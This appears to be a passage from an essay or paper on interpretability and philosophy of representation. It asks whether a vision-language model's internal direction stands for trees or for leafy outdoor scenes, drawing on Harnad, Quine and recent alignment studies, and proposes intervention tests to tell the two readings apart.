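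Asking a model about its state can change that state, even without an image. *Don't Ask* (2026) compares models' numerical ratings of their own emotional states with probe readings. Steering the emotional directions changed the ratings, so the ratings depended on internal states. But they mostly tracked the states after the question, and the rating for one emotion was often more closely related to the probe for another. Researchers who want to know what a model represented while it processed a picture should therefore record its activations before asking, and compare its answer with that record.

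## Why the word "tree" is hard to tie to a visual representation

Researchers can make a direction from examples of dogs, inject it, and have the model answer that it sees a dog, even if the direction stands for furry animals, or for living rooms with a pet in them. When they interpret this result, they assume that the direction stands for dogs. This matters for self-reports, because "A pattern for trees is active in me" can only be true if one of the model's patterns is a pattern for trees.

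Any pattern that carries information about trees also carries some about leaves, shade and parks, so carrying that information isn't enough to make a pattern a representation of trees. People were asking what ties a word to one thing, and not to the things that usually appear with it, before vision-language models existed, and their answers help show where the difficulty lies.

### A dictionary without pictures

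Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer program could have a meaning of their own, not just one for the people who read them. Suppose someone who speaks no language at all has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more strings of characters, never to anything outside the dictionary.

Harnad's solution starts with two kinds of sensory representation. Iconic representations are copies of what reaches the eye that let someone tell two horses apart. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things one might confuse with them. A name attached to a categorical representation is grounded, and descriptions built from grounded names are grounded too. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra on first sight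 from the description "horse with stripes".

Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the categorical features from examples with feedback. A vision-language model looks a lot like what he proposed, but the features a network learns depend on the alternatives it has to tell apart. If its training images show trees in parks and cups on desks, but hardly any lawns without trees, then grass is about as useful as bark for recognizing trees, and training doesn't remove it as a feature.

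### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, described a linguist who studies an unknown language and finds that its speakers accept "Gavagai" in just the situations where an English speaker would accept "Rabbit". The word might apply to rabbits, to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to undetached parts of rabbits. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and a rabbit part. The linguist could ask whether there is one gavagai or two, but would first have to translate "one" and "two". The answer wouldn't settle the meaning, because the linguist could adjust those translations to fit any reading of "gavagai".

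In practice, linguists choose "rabbit". In a later essay quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine attributes this to an unstated maxim that a short word probably names a lasting, fairly uniform object that moves as a whole against a contrasting background. He saw no objective basis for the choice. The maxim is also less helpful with trees because, unlike rabbits, they stay in place.

No photograph could separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because the two always occur together. But a picture of a bare lawn, or of a fig tree in an office, can separate trees from the leafy outdoor scenes they usually appear in. Researchers can therefore make progress on "tree" even if Quine was right about "gavagai".

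### From symbols to vectors

Language models compute with vectors, not the symbols Harnad had in mind. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask what could connect these vectors to the world. They distinguish five senses of "grounding", two of which matter most for images. Sensorimotor grounding links a word's representation to a sensory representation, for example a vector for "tree" to the vectors of image patches. Referential grounding links a representation to the thing it refers to.

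Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because tying vectors to other vectors doesn't explain how any of them connects to a tree. Harnad had considered the link between sensory representations and objects unproblematic because it is purely causal. They reply that causal links are everywhere, and that a causal link alone leaves no room for a representation to be wrong. For a pattern in the model to refer to trees, they require that it carry information about trees, possibly through a long causal chain, and that training have kept it because it carries that information. The second condition gives the pattern a function, so its activation in response to a lamppost in fog is an error.

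On this account, a model can refer to trees without images, because people who have seen trees wrote the text it learned from, and tuning for factual accuracy can select patterns that track the facts. Images are not sufficient either. CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to match pictures with captions, may not meet the second condition, because its training rewards only correct matches. Connecting a vision encoder to a frozen language model adds sensorimotor grounding but does not change referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026) agrees in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

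The second condition is hard to apply to trees. Suppose training kept a pattern because it helped the model describe photographs accurately. If nearly all the leafy scenes in those photographs contained trees, information about trees would have helped as much as information about leafy scenes, and we can't tell from the training history which of them the pattern is for. In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière call worries about determinacy misguided once we treat theories of representation as scientific explanations. That seems a fair answer about rabbit parts, which make no difference to any prediction. But "tree" and "leafy outdoor scene" lead to different predictions about a bare lawn, so anyone explaining the model scientifically has to choose between them or find a better candidate.

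In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model might track features that are useful for prediction but don't match human categories. They also point to newer robot-control models, whose training depends on whether actions succeed. With such training, a robot that can drive over a lawn but not through a tree should learn to distinguish the two fairly quickly.

### Why no single pattern stands out

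The difficulty with "tree" in a vision-language model rests on five premises.

1. The word has several candidate counterparts. There may be one pattern for trees in the vision encoder, another in the projector's output and a third that the language model learned from text. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, traced how internal features affect one another in Gemma 3 4B. Features that encode both the look of a thing and its meaning appeared only in higher layers, and visually similar features still clustered together inside the language model.
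2. The visual evidence is spread out. Gemma's encoder divides an image into 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 visual tokens. A tree that fills a quarter of the picture covers about 64 of these tokens. Some come from bark, some from leaves and some from the sky between branches, so a pattern that appears at many of them may stand for a part or a texture.
3. Trees usually come with sky and grass. A pattern for the whole scene therefore predicts the word nearly as well as a pattern for the tree.
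4. Text statistics alone can produce the word. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, cite a case in which a model answers that a dog has four legs although the dog in the picture has three.
5. The word has loose boundaries. Speakers may hesitate over palms, bonsai and trees in paintings, and botany doesn't decide the matter, because trees are not one group of related plants. Palms are closer relatives of grasses than of oaks, and oaks are closer to strawberries than to pines.

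So several patterns may fit the evidence about equally well, and the word's presence in the training captions doesn't single out one of them. The sky and grass are the most serious problem, because they allow a wrong pattern to pass ordinary tests. The spread over layers and patches is less serious, since a concept could consist of many patterns that respond to the same things and work together. The loose boundary may not be a defect, since a model whose pattern responds weakly to palms could be matching English speakers' use of the word fairly closely.

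### An invented tree direction

The numbers in this example are made up. Researchers compute a direction by the usual subtraction, using photographs with and without trees. They count the direction as active when an image's score exceeds a threshold. On 1,000 ordinary photographs, half of them with trees, this rule separates the two groups with 95% accuracy. But the direction is active on 45 of 100 photographs of lawns without trees, and on only 40 of 100 photographs of indoor bonsai. When the researchers steer with it, the model's captions begin to mention trees.

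The 95% accuracy is weaker evidence for "tree" than it looks if few of the treeless photographs show lawns. Suppose that only 20 of the 500 do. If the direction is active on 45% of these, they account for 9 of the 50 errors. With the other 41 errors unchanged, accuracy would be 93.9% if the direction were active on all 20 lawns and 95.9% if it were active on none, a difference of only two percentage points.

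The results for the lawns and the bonsai show that something is wrong, but neither reading fits them perfectly. Counting the mistakes requires first deciding what the direction represents. If it represents trees, it makes 45 mistakes on the lawns and 60 on the bonsai. If it represents leafy outdoor scenes, it is correctly inactive on those 60 bonsai and wrong about the other 40, and the lawns are hard to score because a lawn is green but not very leafy.

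Steering shows that the direction can affect the caption. But a direction that represented leafy outdoor scenes would have the same effect, because captions of such scenes tend to mention trees, and so would a direction that only made the word "tree" more likely.

### Tests that would narrow it down

The researchers could vary the tree and the greenery separately. Suppose the average score is 10 for trees outdoors, 5 for lawns without trees, 5 for small trees in bare rooms and 0 for bare rooms without trees. Adding a tree raises the score by 5 in either setting, and adding greenery raises it by 5 with or without a tree. The direction would be an even mixture of tree and greenery. With a threshold slightly above 5, it would be active on a little under half of the lawns and of the indoor trees, much as in the example.

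Other results would favour one reading over the other:

| Test | If the direction stands for trees | If it stands for leafy outdoor scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the tree out of a park photograph | The score falls sharply | The score falls only a little |
| Place a tree on a bare stage | The score rises | The score hardly changes |
| Steer while the model describes an empty white room | The caption puts a tree in the room | The caption mentions grass and sky too, or moves the scene outdoors |
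| Remove the direction while the model describes the tree on the stage | The model has trouble naming the tree | The model still names it |

The last test is weaker than the others, because the model may have the same information elsewhere.

Researchers have already separated other properties in this way. *Frege in the (Residual) Stream* (Paperno, 2026) describes a study in which three open vision-language models had to say whether one object was to the left or right of another. The objects can be swapped in either the picture or the question, leaving the other unchanged. Both swaps flip the right answer, so a model's answers to ordinary questions wouldn't show whether a pattern carries information about the scene or the question. The study found separate directions for an object's position and for its role in the question. Changing the position direction at the words that named the objects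 reversed the model's judgement in up to 75–94% of cases, while random directions had a much weaker effect.

Feucht and colleagues turned an ant into an iPod that was still shiny and reddish-brown. This is encouraging for a similar reason, because it shows that the direction for "ant" did not include everything the photograph associated with the ant. A fairly demanding test of the tree direction would be to replace a tree with a lamppost and check whether the caption still mentions the grass and sky.

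Quine's question about whether there is one gavagai or two also helps distinguish a pattern for trees from a pattern for foliage. A foliage pattern should respond about equally to one large tree and to two small ones that cover the same area. If strengthening the pattern at a second place in the image raised the model's count of trees from one to two, the pattern would more likely represent whole trees. Song, Lepori and Pavlick changed a model's count of coloured shapes with a comparable intervention. Quine could object that this assumes the model's "two" means two, but it would be odd to reinterpret a number word just to keep the hypothesis that the model counts foliage.

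Even after these tests, the researchers might not know whether to call the pattern "tree". It might respond to palms and murals of trees but not to bonsai, so no human word would match it exactly. They could then list what it responds to and what effects it has, and the choice of name would matter less.

### Evidence that words and images line up

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that sufficiently capable vision and language models may come to represent the world in similar ways, since images and text are two views of the same world. If this "Platonic representation hypothesis" is right, the language model's pattern for "tree" would have a natural counterpart in the vision model.

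Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested this with samples of 1,024 images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model. For its caption, they found the ten most similar captions according to a language model that had been trained separately. They then computed

score = average of (number of items in both lists) / 10

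If an oak's ten nearest images and its ten nearest captions have three items in common, the oak scores 0.3. Two unrelated arrangements would score about 0.01.

With good captions, pairs of vision and language models had agreement scores above 0.3, higher than CLIP, whose two encoders learned from matched images and captions. Two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, reached about 0.5. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the best pair of layers in a vision model and a language model reached only 0.143. Vision and language models therefore partly agree, and how much they agree depends on the captions.

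Correcting for noise in the captions can change which language model agrees best with vision models. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that when each scene had a single caption, a sentence encoder with 22 million weights agreed with vision models better than every language model of 7 billion weights in the study. After the correction, the encoder fell behind one family of language models on one dataset.

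*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that vision and language models agree with each other almost as closely as models of the same kind do on coarse categories, but less closely on the finer ordering within a class. It describes the agreement score as measuring translation between two differently organised maps. Both maps may place trees near other plants and far from cars. That would not separate trees from leafy scenes, which are probably close to trees in both maps because people write about and photograph trees and grass together.

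The agreement does extend to some finer judgements. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that a language model's representation of a caption aligned more closely with images people preferred for that caption than with images they did not prefer.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model can use knowledge from text to link a word to images when training never paired the two. They took a small language model and an image encoder trained without text, and trained only the projector connecting them. The training questions asked about specific categories, such as "Is there a koala in this image?" In the strictest version, no question mentioned any of 53 broader categories, such as "animal" or "bird". The models still recognised these categories in new images more often than chance. Using an encoder that had also been trained on text did not significantly improve the results.

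The language model evidently supplied the knowledge that a sparrow is a bird, but the models did not rely on names alone. When Xu and colleagues trained the projector to call hummus a "cardinal" and a bandage a "parrot", the models no longer did better than chance on the broader categories. When the researchers shuffled names only within a category, so that "cardinal" went with pictures of eagles, the models still beat chance. A broad word therefore gets a visual counterpart when the things it covers also look alike.

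A model that had learned "oak", "birch" and "willow" from pictures might learn to recognise a tree without seeing any picture labelled "tree". This is good evidence against the idea that only chance pairings in captions connect the word to the images. But the model could still associate "tree" with the lawn around it, because pictures of oaks and birches resemble each other partly in their surroundings as well as their trunks. The study used photographs centred on single objects, which reduces the influence of the background but also makes the task easier than describing a park.

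Training on images may add little to the category "tree". *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven vision-language models with the language models they came from. Six of the seven did better than their originals at answering questions about written descriptions of scenes when the answers required knowing, for example, that a dog is an animal. But most pairs performed about equally when asked directly whether a cat is an animal, and their word vectors arranged the categories in almost the same way (correlations of 0.95 or higher). If "tree" is typical, a model gets the category mostly from text, and visual training mostly teaches the model when to apply it.

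Some patterns do respond to both words and images. Paperno mentions a well-known feature that is active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and that makes a model describe itself as the bridge when researchers amplify it. This is a strong example of a concept shared between words and images. But the Golden Gate Bridge is a single object with a distinctive shape and its own name, so it avoids most of the difficulties that trees raise.

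### Asking the model what its pattern means

Researchers could also ask the model what its pattern for trees represents. It might answer "tall plants with a woody trunk", which is a good definition of "tree" that the model could have learned from a dictionary. It would probably give the same answer whether the pattern responded to trunks or to lawns.

Injecting the direction before asking the model for a report doesn't help much. The direction promotes the word "tree", so we would expect the model to report a thought about trees under either reading. The same doubt would remain if a verbaliser translated the activation as "a tree in a park", even if the activation could be reconstructed well from that phrase.

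A self-description is more informative when it includes a testable prediction. Researchers could ask the model whether the pattern would be active for a lawn without trees or for a bonsai on a desk, and compare its answers with measurements. If the model correctly predicted that the pattern would respond to nearly half of the lawns, it could not have taken that from a dictionary definition of "tree". Li, Guo and colleagues have already trained models to predict the results of interventions on activations, so training a model to make such predictions seems feasible. Anyone with access to the activations could measure the responses to lawns directly, so the model's answer would be most valuable if it mentioned something the researchers had not thought of testing, such as hedges.

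The words "lawn", "bonsai" and "hedge" in these answers need visual counterparts just as "tree" does. A model that could only explain each word with other words would never connect any of them to an image, which is the problem with Harnad's dictionary. But the researchers can find their own photographs of hedges and check whether the pattern responds.
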